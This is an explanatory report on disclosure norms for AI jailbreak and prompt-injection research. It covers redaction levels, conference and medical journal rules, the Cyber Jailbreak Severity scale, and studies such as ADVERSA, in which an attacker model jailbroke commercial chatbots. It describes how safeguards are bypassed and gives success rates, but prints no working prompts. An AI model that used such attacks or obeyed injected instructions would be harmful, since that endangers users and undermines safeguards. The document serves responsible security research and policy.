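# Disclosure norms for AI jailbreak findings published outside machine learning venues

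## Jailbreak prompts and the case for and against printing them

Disclosure norms are the rules and habits that determine how much of a hazardous finding a researcher makes public, to whom and when. They matter a good deal for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get an AI model to produce something its safeguards are meant to block. Researchers in medicine, social science, the humanities and law now run their own jailbreak tests, for instance to see whether they can get a chatbot to write false health advice, and publish the results in their own fields' journals. They must decide whether to print the exact words that worked. Editors and reviewers also have a say, and some existing journal practices bear on the decision. Many journals use a reporting checklist, which lists the details they expect every study of a given type to state. Some publish a peer review file, which contains the reviewers'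 reports and the authors' replies.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injection

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue or answer the text a person gives it, called the prompt. After this training alone, a model may explain how to make a poison about as readily as how to make soup, so companies add safeguards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses four kinds on its model Fable 5. It trains the model to decline certain requests, controls who has access, looks for misuse after the fact, and runs classifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains to security practitioners that a classifier is a smaller AI system that runs beside the main one and stops the reply when a request or an answer looks harmful. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a similar combination of training,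 blocking and monitoring. The safeguards are layered so that one can catch what another misses.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block too much, including harmless requests that fall within what the company calls a "safety margin". A jailbreak can therefore defeat a safeguard and still produce only what a textbook would provide. Industry effort is also uneven across subjects. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. Health disinformation and self-harm are not among its main subjects.

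In a jailbreak, the user is trying to get material the model would otherwise block. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts text into the model's input, often without the user's knowledge, and the model follows it as an instruction. The user is usually the victim, as when someone hides a line in a web page that an assistant has to summarise. OWASP, an organisation that publishes ranked lists of software security risks, counts jailbreaking as one form of prompt injection, and Resilient Cyber follows that classification. The difference matters for disclosure because a printed injection endangers people who never set out to misuse anything.

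An exploit prompt is the exact wording of a jailbreak or prompt injection that works on a named model. Printing one creates what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an information hazard, a risk that spreading true information will let someone cause harm. Studies that produce such prompts are dual-use research because researchers do them for a good purpose, but other people could use the results to do serious damage.

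### How much a paper can disclose

Authors have more choices than printing the prompt or staying silent. The table sets out six levels at which they can disclose a jailbreak.

| What the authors publish | What a reader gains | What a would-be attacker still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The existence of the flaw | The model's name and how often its safeguards failed | A method |
| The class of method | The general family of technique | A working version of it |
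| A redacted template | The build of the prompt, without the decisive wording | The missing wording |
| The full prompt | Text ready to paste | Only access to a model on which it still works |
| The harmful outputs | The material the safeguards should have blocked | A way to produce more of it |
| The code | A program that generates or sends prompts in bulk | Access to a model and the skill to run the program |

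The rows cannot be ranked neatly by risk, because outputs can be harmful even when the prompt is withheld. People can circulate a page of persuasive falsehoods about a vaccine without knowing how the researcher obtained it, and a working synthesis route for a nerve agent is dangerous wherever it is printed. In other studies the outputs are harmless and only the prompt calls for caution.

Redaction means publishing a finding without the parts that would let a reader repeat the attack. Anthropic published its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) in redacted form, in part, it said, because the full text contains information that could help attackers. Under controlled access, authors give the full materials only to people whose identity and purpose they have checked. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) accept that confidentiality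 agreements should cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but they want researchers to be free to describe their work at a high level once the company has fixed the flaw or a reasonable period has passed.

### From software flaws to GPT-2

Computer security faced this choice decades earlier. Someone who finds a flaw in a program can publish it, which gives criminals a way to exploit it before a repair exists, or can tell only the maker, who may then do nothing. Coordinated disclosure, formerly called responsible disclosure, is a compromise in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to the CERT Coordination Center, which since 1988 has collected reports of flaws, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories once the fixes were out. They describe the usual embargo as a few months. Bug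 bounties and safe harbours support the practice. A bug bounty is a company programme that pays outsiders who report flaws under its terms, and a safe harbour is a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test a system in good faith.

The vocabulary entered AI in February 2019 with GPT-2, a text-generating model from OpenAI. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Crootof (2019) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that OpenAI first released a small version with 117 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. In May it released a version with 345 million and announced that it would share the two largest, with 762 million and 1.5 billion, with a few partners working on countermeasures. By late October, Crootof expected the full release any day.

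OpenAI called its plan to withhold the largest version of GPT-2 at first "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces that phrase to computer security. Critics also cited security practice. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt the model and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them, Aaron Gokaslan, argued that software researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw. Connor Leahy, a self-described curious hacker, also rebuilt the largest version but chose not to release it, to help establish a norm of restraint. The team behind Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could learn to detect it, initially held back its largest version and gave it only to researchers who asked by email.

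The analogy between delaying GPT-2's release and a software embargo was loose from the start. An embargo gives developers time to repair a flaw, but GPT-2 had no flaw to repair, since its danger lay in doing well what OpenAI had built it to do. The delay gave the rest of society time to prepare, which is a much vaguer goal. A jailbreak looks closer to the software case, because there is a defect and usually a company that can work on it.

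### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe examine when the software analogy holds by comparing how much publishing a finding helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider two factors on the attackers' side. The first is counterfactual possession, meaning whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, by finding it themselves or from one another. The second is whether they can absorb and apply it. A paper that contains everything needed for an attack is worse than one that requires further expertise and equipment. Publication therefore makes the most difference to people in a middle band of ability, called the "Goldilocks zone", who can use the knowledge but could not discover it. Ready-made exploit code extends the zone to people with almost no skill, and a full jailbreak prompt surely does the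 same, since a reader need only copy it.

The same two considerations apply to defenders, along with three more: whether publication will bring extra people to work on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it. Software flaws are easier to fix than most. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates carry it to users. Flaws in door locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only full remedy was to replace such systems by hand, building by building. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility, but he came from computer security, where publishing was normal.

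The two authors tentatively conclude from this that publication will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. Their main reason is that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. For example, criminals who fake a chief executive's voice on the telephone exploit people's trust in voices, which nobody can patch. The framework leaves out every benefit of openness other than security, including scientific progress, so an unfavourable result is only one input to a decision about publishing.

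Crootof points out that authors can release withheld material later but cannot take it back once it is released. She does not think this settles the matter in favour of secrecy, because strict precaution would stifle useful work and an organisation may cite danger when it is really protecting its own interests.

### Whether a company can patch a jailbreak

Opinion in the industry is split on how easily jailbreaks can be fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let them block a whole class from a few examples. They report Google's view that such repairs need "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". The clearest single case suggests that fixes can be quick. In June 2026, after outside researchers reported a way past the safeguards of Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier within the month. According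 to Resilient Cyber, it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, a result that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation verified.

That repair dealt with one technique. A software patch closes a hole for good, but people can reword a request to a language model in endlessly many ways. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, and Anthropic itself considers full robustness probably impossible. Failure rates do fall, however. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many jailbreaks already on file at the bounty company 0DIN still worked on successive Claude models: 130 on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last number is a minimum because 0DIN lost access before it had finished testing, and all three are the company's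 own counts. Even so, they matter to journals, because a developer may replace a model during the months an article spends in review, and an editor cannot assume that the printed prompt will fail on the new version.

A low success rate per jailbreak attempt is also less reassuring than it seems when an attacker can try again. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt aimed at chemical weapons help will succeed. In November 2026, the chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, which real ones are not quite, the chance of at least one success in n tries at a rate p would be 1 − (1 − p)^n. For twenty tries, that chance would be about 25% against the first model and 69% against the second.

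It also matters who has to act. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, that company can change the safeguards for every user at once, much as it could fix a flaw in a website. If a prompt works on several companies' models, each company has to make its own repair. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, its member companies agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. Each developer still has to install the remedies it learns about. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that when the non-profit FAR.AI tested four leading models in July 2026, two withstood the testing and two were broken for under $300 each. The minimum standard that FAR.AI then proposed consists entirely of defences that other developers already run.

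Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of one such model, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor. The developer can't recall or repair copies that people have already downloaded, so an embargo before publication gains little. On the other hand, if simple techniques already succeed this often, printing one more prompt gives attackers little that they lack.

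### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

These decisions would be easier with an agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, in July 2026, after a dispute with the US government over Fable 5. It was modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. DREAD, an earlier scheme that Crootof mentions, combined damage, reliability, ease of exploit, number of people affected and ease of discovery.

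Anthropic's scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
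- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill in handling language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

The total is a floor. Assessors may raise the level, for example when no repair is in sight, and may not lower it.

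Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a model to do expert-level hacking work on many kinds of target on the first try, and she tells only the company. The jailbreak scores high on capability gain, breadth and ease of weaponization, but 0 on discoverability because a trusted reporter is keeping the technique confidential. A year later, a journal prints her prompt in an appendix, and it still works. Capability gain and breadth are unchanged, provided other tools have not caught up in the meantime. Ease of weaponization is also unchanged, because Anthropic scores it on the assumption that the attacker already has the technique. Publication therefore makes the jailbreak more severe only by raising discoverability from 0 to its maximum.

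Partial disclosure would probably make a jailbreak easier to find than withholding it would, but harder than printing the full prompt. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes three levels of discoverability: techniques that are already public, those that a standard testing effort would find, and those that take specialist work and stay confidential. An article that names only the class of method might move a jailbreak from the third level to the second, depending on how much work it would take to fill in the missing details.

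Many jailbreak prompts would score CJS-0 because they give attackers no new capability, and a capability gain of zero ends the scoring. One of Anthropic's examples is a jailbreak that yields a standard database attack of the kind found in common tutorials. Another is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers something new, but one that finds it today does not, since every scanner detects it. On this reasoning, printing a prompt that releases only common knowledge does no harm worth rating.

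The scale covers only cyber misuse, and excludes even fraud without malware, so it cannot rate a prompt that produces health disinformation or encouragement to self-harm. Extending it to these cases would be awkward because capability gain is about what helps a skilled attacker. A false article about cancer treatment teaches an expert nothing but can still mislead a patient, and the person at risk from self-harm content may be the one typing the prompt. Other scoring systems cover somewhat more. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes one from 0DIN that rates how much prohibited content a model gives out, in areas such as illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright. The Frontier Model Forum also proposed a rating system in November 2026, and *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) lists its criteria as capability gain, scope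 and ease of deployment. An editor at a medical journal can use the reasoning about discoverability in Anthropic's draft, but cannot get a score from it.

### Why authors print prompts anyway

The most academic reason for printing jailbreak prompts is replication. Readers cannot check a result without knowing what the researchers typed, and small changes of wording can change what a model does. When his team released a language model in full in 2019, Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued more broadly that researchers need access to such tools to expose and guard against malicious uses. The argument is sound but limited, because the exact wording helps only someone who can still use the same version of the model, and companies change and retire versions. Publication can also spoil a prompt as a test. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they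 stay out of the text developers use to train new models. Controlled access would serve most replicators as well as an appendix does, though it would add some delay and somebody would have to vet the requests.

Other authors want to put pressure on companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that when reporting channels fail, some researchers publish to force a quick fix, and others for attention or in retaliation. They also describe jailbreakers who would rather post their findings on social media than sign an agreement that silences them indefinitely. Public embarrassment may well move a company that has ignored private reports, but with downloaded models there may be no company able to respond. An author who gives private notice with a fixed publication date can apply much of the same pressure and still leave the prompt out when publishing.

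The third reason for printing a prompt is that the method is already public. Sometimes this is true, and Anthropic's scale then supports the author's case, because the method had the highest discoverability rating before the journal published it. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the weaker argument that somebody else would soon have published it anyway. If every author reasoned this way, everything would be published, so they propose asking instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

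Even the stronger version needs care, because a method can be public when the working prompt is not. Gleave's group found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across a wide range of harmful requests in two of four leading models. It built them from simple techniques that anyone could look up, but combining them took work. Similarly, many of the large number of prompts circulating online are out of date. A study that tries fifty of them and prints the three that still work, with success rates, saves an attacker from testing the other forty-seven.

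## Disclosure rules and practice at security and machine learning venues

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and publish the accepted ones, as journals do. The four leading security conferences are USENIX Security, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), ACM CCS and NDSS. The best-known machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main ones on language technology. Each year the organisers set conditions in a call for papers and can reject papers that ignore them, so a disclosure norm has some force at these conferences if the organisers have written it down.

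### When authors have to tell the company

Security conferences adopted written ethics rules fairly late. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues read 99 calls for papers from the four security conferences, the oldest from 1998. They found the first mention of research ethics in 2013, when USENIX Security added a single sentence. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and ACM CCS in 2017.

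USENIX Security had the strictest disclosure timing in 2026. It expected researchers to tell the product's vendor about vulnerabilities "as soon as they are discovered", "absent strong and convincing reasons otherwise". USENIX reasoned that delay leaves people exposed, because repairs take time and an attacker may find the same flaw independently. Authors who wanted to wait had to argue that the delay served users, and reviewers could reject a paper that offered no such argument. Authors also had to state whom they had told and what happened as a result. For flaws that affect many organisations, USENIX suggested using a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which might suit a jailbreak that works on several companies' models.

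IEEE S&P requires authors submitting to its 2027 symposium to disclose vulnerabilities "no later than the rebuttal deadline", when their answers to reviewers' questions are due. It strongly recommends disclosing before submission, and authors who have not done so must explain why and describe their plan. Because the committee does not accept papers conditionally, reviewers judge what authors have already done and may treat missing disclosure as grounds for rejection. The chairs will consider a longer delay only in exceptional situations.

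*Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues, 2024) quotes the symposium's 2025 rule. Under that rule, authors did not have to tell anyone before submitting, but the committee considered notice of 45 to 90 days before publication consistent with authors' ethical obligations. Vendors should now learn of a flaw before the committee decides on the paper, but the call no longer specifies a number of days for repair.

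The other two conferences, ACM CCS and NDSS, ask for less. *On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) compared the calls of ten security and privacy conferences from 2018 to 2026. ACM CCS introduced an ethics section in 2026 for papers that raise ethical concerns, with "real-world vulnerability analysis" as one example. The section mentions responsible disclosure as one step that can reduce harm but does not require it. Through 2025, NDSS asked authors to discuss a disclosure plan if they reported "a potentially high-impact vulnerability". Its 2026 call says more about ethics but still limits disclosure to security vulnerabilities.

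Jailbreaks seem to fall under the rules of the two stricter conferences. USENIX listed prompt injection and jailbreaks among the attacks it wanted papers about in 2026, and IEEE S&P's rule covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which on a plain reading includes a commercial chatbot. But authors may disagree about what counts as a vulnerability, and a phrase like "high-impact vulnerability" leaves the decision to them. If a chatbot can be made to write a false article about vaccines, one author could consider that a security flaw and another simply bad behaviour by a product.

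USENIX has since relaxed its requirements. In 2025 it made an ethics section compulsory for every paper. Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate of over 20% in that year's first cycle, mainly because of missing sections. Some of the 20 researchers they interviewed warned that too much regulation would produce mere compliance, with authors asking a language model to write the section. For 2027, USENIX only encourages an ethics appendix. The preliminary call has no vulnerability rule of its own and refers authors to the 2026 guidelines. Reviewers must still assess the ethics of every paper, and the chairs can reject one on those grounds, so an author who found a jailbreak and leaves out the appendix risks rejection.

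### Ethics committees and their powers

Ethics committees at security venues were partly a response to a scandal. In 2021 IEEE S&P accepted a paper by University of Minnesota researchers who had deliberately sent flawed code to the developers of the Linux operating system, without their consent, to test whether they could get it accepted. During peer review the researchers consulted their university's ethics board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects, according to *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers later withdrew the paper. In 2022 both IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees.

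Committee chairs described the usual procedure to Hantke and colleagues. A reviewer flags a paper, one or two committee members read it and question the authors through the submission system, and the committee makes a recommendation. The committee has no formal power to reject papers, so the programme chairs decide. They sometimes publish a contested paper with a statement about its ethics. NDSS also has a committee, while ACM CCS leaves ethical questions to the chairs of its subject tracks.

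A committee that sees only what reviewers flag may miss a working exploit prompt in an appendix if no reviewer thinks it matters. IEEE S&P does not require reviewers to read appendices. It does require authors who develop "new modes of attack" to discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm, which should alert reviewers to the issue.

Under USENIX's 2026 guidelines, approval from a university ethics board does not replace the authors' own analysis, because USENIX does not expect such boards to know security research or its customs. This also matters well outside computer science, because ethics boards exist mainly to protect research participants, and a study in which a researcher types prompts into a chatbot may have none. A board can then correctly report that it has nothing to review, without anyone having considered whether to print the prompts.

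Even attentive reviewers may disagree. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) traces some of these disputes to a difference that committee members often do not notice, which is that some judge a decision by its consequences and others by the duties and rights involved. In one of the paper's dilemmas, a committee member finds, in a confidential submission, an undisclosed flaw in a product made by the member's own employer. Warning the employer would protect users but betray the authors. The same dilemma could arise with a jailbreak, since the IEEE S&P 2027 committee includes researchers from Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its members may not pass submissions to colleagues. The reviewer does not face this choice if the authors have already told the company.

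### Rules that favour release

Conferences have asked authors to take care over vulnerabilities, but they have also pressed them to publish more of their materials. In 2026, USENIX Security required authors to supply their artefacts, such as code, data and scripts, at submission. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, authors who do not share them publicly and permanently face immediate rejection, even after conditional acceptance. The call for papers allowed exceptions if authors explained them, and one acceptable reason was "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed".

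The wording of that exception suits a software flaw with a patch on the way. It is harder to apply to open-weight models, because new defences will not reach copies already downloaded. Under the broader 2027 wording, "adversarial risk" is an acceptable reason for not publishing an artefact. USENIX still wants authors to give reviewers the withheld material if at all possible, and the reviewers must keep it confidential. This controlled access lets reviewers check that the prompts work without the conference publishing them.

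Under the 2027 rules, the appendix on sharing materials is compulsory and the one on ethics is voluntary. An author with fifty working jailbreak prompts must therefore justify withholding them, but need not write a separate justification for releasing them unless a reviewer asks. IEEE S&P puts less pressure on authors, since it strongly encourages them to share artefacts but does not make acceptance depend on it.

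The publication timetable gives companies some time for repair. Authors submitted papers to USENIX Security's first 2027 cycle by August 25, 2026, and final papers are due on January 14, 2027. A company told on the day of submission would have more than four months before the paper appeared. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold an accepted paper until the symposium opens on August 11, 2027, which would give the company almost a year. However, both USENIX and IEEE S&P allow authors to post a preprint, a public draft, during review, which can make the findings public before the company has had time to respond.

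### The 2024 recommendations and the machine learning conferences

In July 2024, Cranor and colleagues proposed common guidance for organisers of computing conferences, which no conference has to adopt. The four authors, from Carnegie Mellon University, Meta, Lehigh University and Colby College, made up a subcommittee of the Computing Research Association (CRA) working group on socially responsible computing. Members of the association's board commented on a draft.

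The subcommittee says conferences "may wish" to recommend or require that authors reporting vulnerabilities either describe how they have told, or will tell, the people affected, or explain why they are not doing so and what else they are doing to reduce harm. It says vendors should have enough time to repair the flaw before publication, but sets no number of days. It adds that it may sometimes be right to withhold certain results until repairs have succeeded. It also recommends a separate ethics committee for papers that reviewers flag, and wants conferences to publish the number and outcomes of their ethics reviews. It calls preprint archives, which lack the oversight of a conference or journal, a "work in progress".

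The report's examples suggest that security and machine learning venues differ in their rules on telling vendors. Both of its model rules on the subject come from security conferences, IEEE S&P and USENIX Security. The rules it quotes from machine learning and language technology venues cover other subjects. The 2023 NeurIPS code of ethics covers research on human participants and calls for papers to include "the information sufficient for the reproduction of results described". The reporting checklist of ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the ACL conferences, covers where data came from, whether researchers used it as its makers intended, and how they obtained consent.

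The subcommittee did not search exhaustively for examples, and its NeurIPS and ACL texts date from 2022 and 2023, so the contrast is only suggestive, though it fits the history of the two fields. Security researchers study products that other people sell, so they had to work out long ago how to deal with the sellers. Many machine learning researchers study models and datasets they built or downloaded, and worry more about whether others can repeat the result and whether the people in the data agreed to be included. NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review have both tried separate ethics committees, so the gap is not a lack of ethics review as such. But an author who follows only a reproducibility rule has a reason to print a jailbreak prompt and no instruction to tell the company first.

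### How often security authors report disclosure

Sri Ramulu and colleagues examined all 1,154 papers that the four main security conferences published in 2024. They recorded by hand whether each paper discussed ethics, whether it had a dedicated ethics section, and whether it mentioned responsible disclosure or vulnerability disclosure. Three researchers each coded the first 30 papers and resolved their disagreements. Two then coded independently in batches of 30, meeting after each batch. From the 461st paper on, one person coded each paper, and the lead author checked a random tenth of the total.

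The researchers found that 257 of the 1,154 papers (22%) mentioned disclosing vulnerabilities. The other 78% did not necessarily neglect a duty to disclose, since many security papers report no particular flaw and instead prove theorems, propose safer designs or present methods for finding vulnerabilities. The compliance rate is unknown because the researchers did not count the papers that reported a flaw somebody ought to hear about. In two purely hypothetical cases, 257 disclosures would mean a rate of 86% if 300 papers had reported such a flaw, and 43% if 600 had.

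The numerator has problems as well. Authors may tell a vendor without mentioning it in the paper, and a sentence about responsible disclosure does not show that the vendor received a usable report or fixed anything. The level of detail also varied. Some papers had whole sections on what they had disclosed and why, and one made a modest redaction, omitting the brand names of vulnerable devices and citing ethical concerns.

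The audit is more informative about ethics reporting in general. It found no ethics discussion in 839 papers, at a time when none of the four conferences required one. Of the 116 papers with human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, and all but 17 mentioned a review board. Of the other 1,038 papers, 213 discussed ethics, or about one in five. Security researchers evidently write about ethics when they have an established procedure, such as board approval, to report.

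Koch and colleagues came closer to a real compliance rate by sampling only papers whose authors had actively looked for flaws. They searched titles and abstracts from the ten conferences for papers about detecting vulnerabilities, and spread the sample over the years from 2018. Of 23 security papers, 16 reported disclosure. They selected privacy papers in a similar way, searching for work on violations of European or Californian data protection law, and only 4 of 19 reported disclosure.

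These samples are small, and 16 of 23 falls well short of the strict requirement that Koch and colleagues believe they see in security. The gap between the two groups is still wide, especially since both publish at some of the same conferences. Koch and colleagues do not think privacy researchers are necessarily at fault, because some reasons for disclosing a security flaw do not apply to an unlawful cookie banner. A similar split could easily arise over jailbreaks, between researchers who see them as vulnerabilities and those who see them as evidence about how a model behaves.

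### Disclosure in language technology papers

Research on attacks against language models also appears at language technology conferences, where the security tradition is weaker. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, 60 from 2019 to 2023 and 20 from 2024. The researchers searched for "security" combined with terms for particular kinds of attack, including adversarial attacks, which alter a model's input to mislead it, and backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model.

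Researchers checked 80 papers for any statement about coordinated disclosure, looking in the introduction, conclusion, ethics and limitations sections, and footnotes. If they found none, they searched the full text for words such as "disclose", "contact" and "company". None of the papers said that its authors had told a vendor, and 41 did not discuss ethics. Among the rest, views of the danger varied widely. Some teams that proposed defences thought misuse of their work was impossible, while another worried that attackers would study its defence to get around it.

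None of the papers reported disclosure, but some authors may have written to a company without saying so. Many of the papers also attacked small models that the researchers had trained themselves, or outdated public ones such as Google's BERT, and a vendor might have had little use for a report about those. Lent and colleagues reply that companies still distribute official versions of the older models, and that papers on newer commercial systems did not report disclosure either. Their search terms did not include jailbreaks, so the result describes the surrounding field and does not give a disclosure rate for jailbreak papers. They also mention a counterexample from outside the sample, in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues told OpenAI that they could steal part of a commercial model and published their 2024 paper after the company had responded.

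Lent and colleagues recommend that researchers contact the affected parties 60 to 90 days before publication and say in the paper that they did so. For open-weight models, they want researchers to make their best effort to reach the developer or the platform that hosts the files, if only by posting a report on the model's public page. They concede that coordinated disclosure fits language models imperfectly, partly because retraining a model may cost too much. Disclosure is also hard to scale, because a team can run the same test on thirty models overnight but has to correspond with the companies one at a time.

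Lent and colleagues are less cautious about code. Where appropriate, they want authors to release a working demonstration of the attack, and they count it as a failing that 36% of the papers came without usable code. They argue that criminals will take the time to rebuild an attack from its description, while busy defenders will not. This is plausible for a backdoor, which takes some skill to build, but weaker for a jailbreak prompt, which any reader can copy and a defender at the company can get by private report. The recommendation does allow for this, since authors who judge release inappropriate need only explain why. Lent and colleagues suggest that those authors then consider whether to publish at all.

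### A compromise in a 2026 preprint

Some authors now neither publish their prompts nor contact the companies whose models they tested. Owiredu-Ashley (2026) explains this choice unusually clearly in *ADVERSA*. The author, an independent researcher, trained a language model to write attack prompts and tested it on three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2). The attacking model had one conversation of up to ten rounds with each commercial model for each of five harmful goals. Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three of them in the first round.

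Owiredu-Ashley names the general approaches that worked but withholds the wording, arguing that exact templates could help attackers without a matching benefit to research. Researchers who want to replicate the study can ask the author for the full materials. The preprint also leaves out descriptions of two of the five goals and offers summaries to "verified AI safety researchers", but does not explain how the author will verify them. Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the three companies before publication because "no novel technical vulnerability was identified", as the approaches were already in the literature.

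The reason for withholding the prompts is sound, but the reason for not telling the companies is less convincing. A company may know all about a class of methods and still not know that a particular version gets full compliance from its current model on the first attempt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave observe that developers can sometimes block a whole class from a few examples, so even four successes might have been useful. However, one conversation per goal is weak evidence, and a company could reasonably have treated the report as routine. An email would still have taken little effort. Reviewers at IEEE S&P could have objected to the omission, but a preprint has no reviewers. Owiredu-Ashley at least states and defends the decision, which none of the authors in Lent and colleagues' sample did.

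The study also illustrates how hard it is to withhold prompts while releasing everything else. Owiredu-Ashley lists both the attacking model and the code among the released materials. Anyone with enough computing power could use the model to write new prompts, although it sometimes refused to attack and, in longer trial conversations, began to agree politely with its target.

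## Disclosure rules at medical, social science and law journals

Editors in medicine, social science and law wrote most of their policies to address other problems, such as hidden funding and patient privacy. An author with a working exploit prompt therefore has to apply general rules on methods, data sharing, confidentiality and ethics approval. Several of those rules favour printing the prompt, and one can make it harder to warn the company that makes the model.

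### The rules that medical journals share

Many medical journals follow the *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025) from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). The recommendations cover authorship, peer review, conflicts of interest, corrections and other topics, but contain nothing about findings that readers could misuse. The committee's examples of scientific misconduct are fabricated or falsified data, deliberately concealed interests and plagiarism. It tells journals not to advertise products proven to be seriously harmful to health, but gives no similar advice about the contents of articles. The committee wrote the recommendations for its member journals. Many other journals follow them voluntarily, and the committee has no authority to monitor or enforce them.

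The committee revised the document in January 2026. The changes listed in ICMJE (2026) concern AI in publishing, authors' access to data, agreements with sponsors, misconduct, trial registration and the reporting of funding. Under the new principles in ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, people who use AI to write, review or edit should say which tool they used and for what purpose, and they remain responsible for errors and plagiarism in its output. The JAMA Network, which publishes JAMA and its sister journals, updated its AI guidance later that year. According to NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026), the update explains when and how authors should disclose AI use and why the network prohibits some uses.

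Rules on declaring chatbot use address a real problem, but they don't cover the publication of jailbreaks. An author can declare every use of a chatbot correctly and still print a prompt that makes the chatbot give dangerous medical advice.

ICMJE gives editors-in-chief full authority over what their journals publish and when. They may reject an article at any time before publication, including for reasons unrelated to its quality. An editor worried about a jailbreak prompt in an appendix could therefore ask the authors to redact it, or negotiate a delay while the company fixes the flaw. But nothing in the recommendations would prompt an editor to consider either step, whereas IEEE S&P requires authors to describe whom they have told about a flaw.

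Editors need to consider redacting a jailbreak prompt before publication, because their options afterwards are limited. ICMJE considers removing a published article "almost never justified", because readers may have downloaded it even if it was online only briefly. Retracted articles stay public with a label. Corrections are for errors of fact, and a jailbreak prompt that works as described is not an error. Even if an editor did replace the article with a redacted version, the journal would have to archive the earlier one, though ICMJE allows it to keep the archive closed and supply that version only on request.

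### Prompts as part of the methods

ICMJE's main instruction on prompts favours disclosure. It asks authors who used AI to conduct a study to describe its use in enough detail for others to replicate the approach, "including the tool used, version, and prompts where applicable". The committee makes no exception for harmful prompts, and its list of changes for 2026 does not mention the passage. "Where applicable" is more naturally read as exempting AI tools that take no prompts, such as a program that reads X-rays, than as letting authors choose whether to disclose their prompts.

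The instruction makes sense in medicine, where authors must also identify every drug and chemical precisely and give its dose. But publishing a dose rarely lets readers do something that a safeguard would have prevented.

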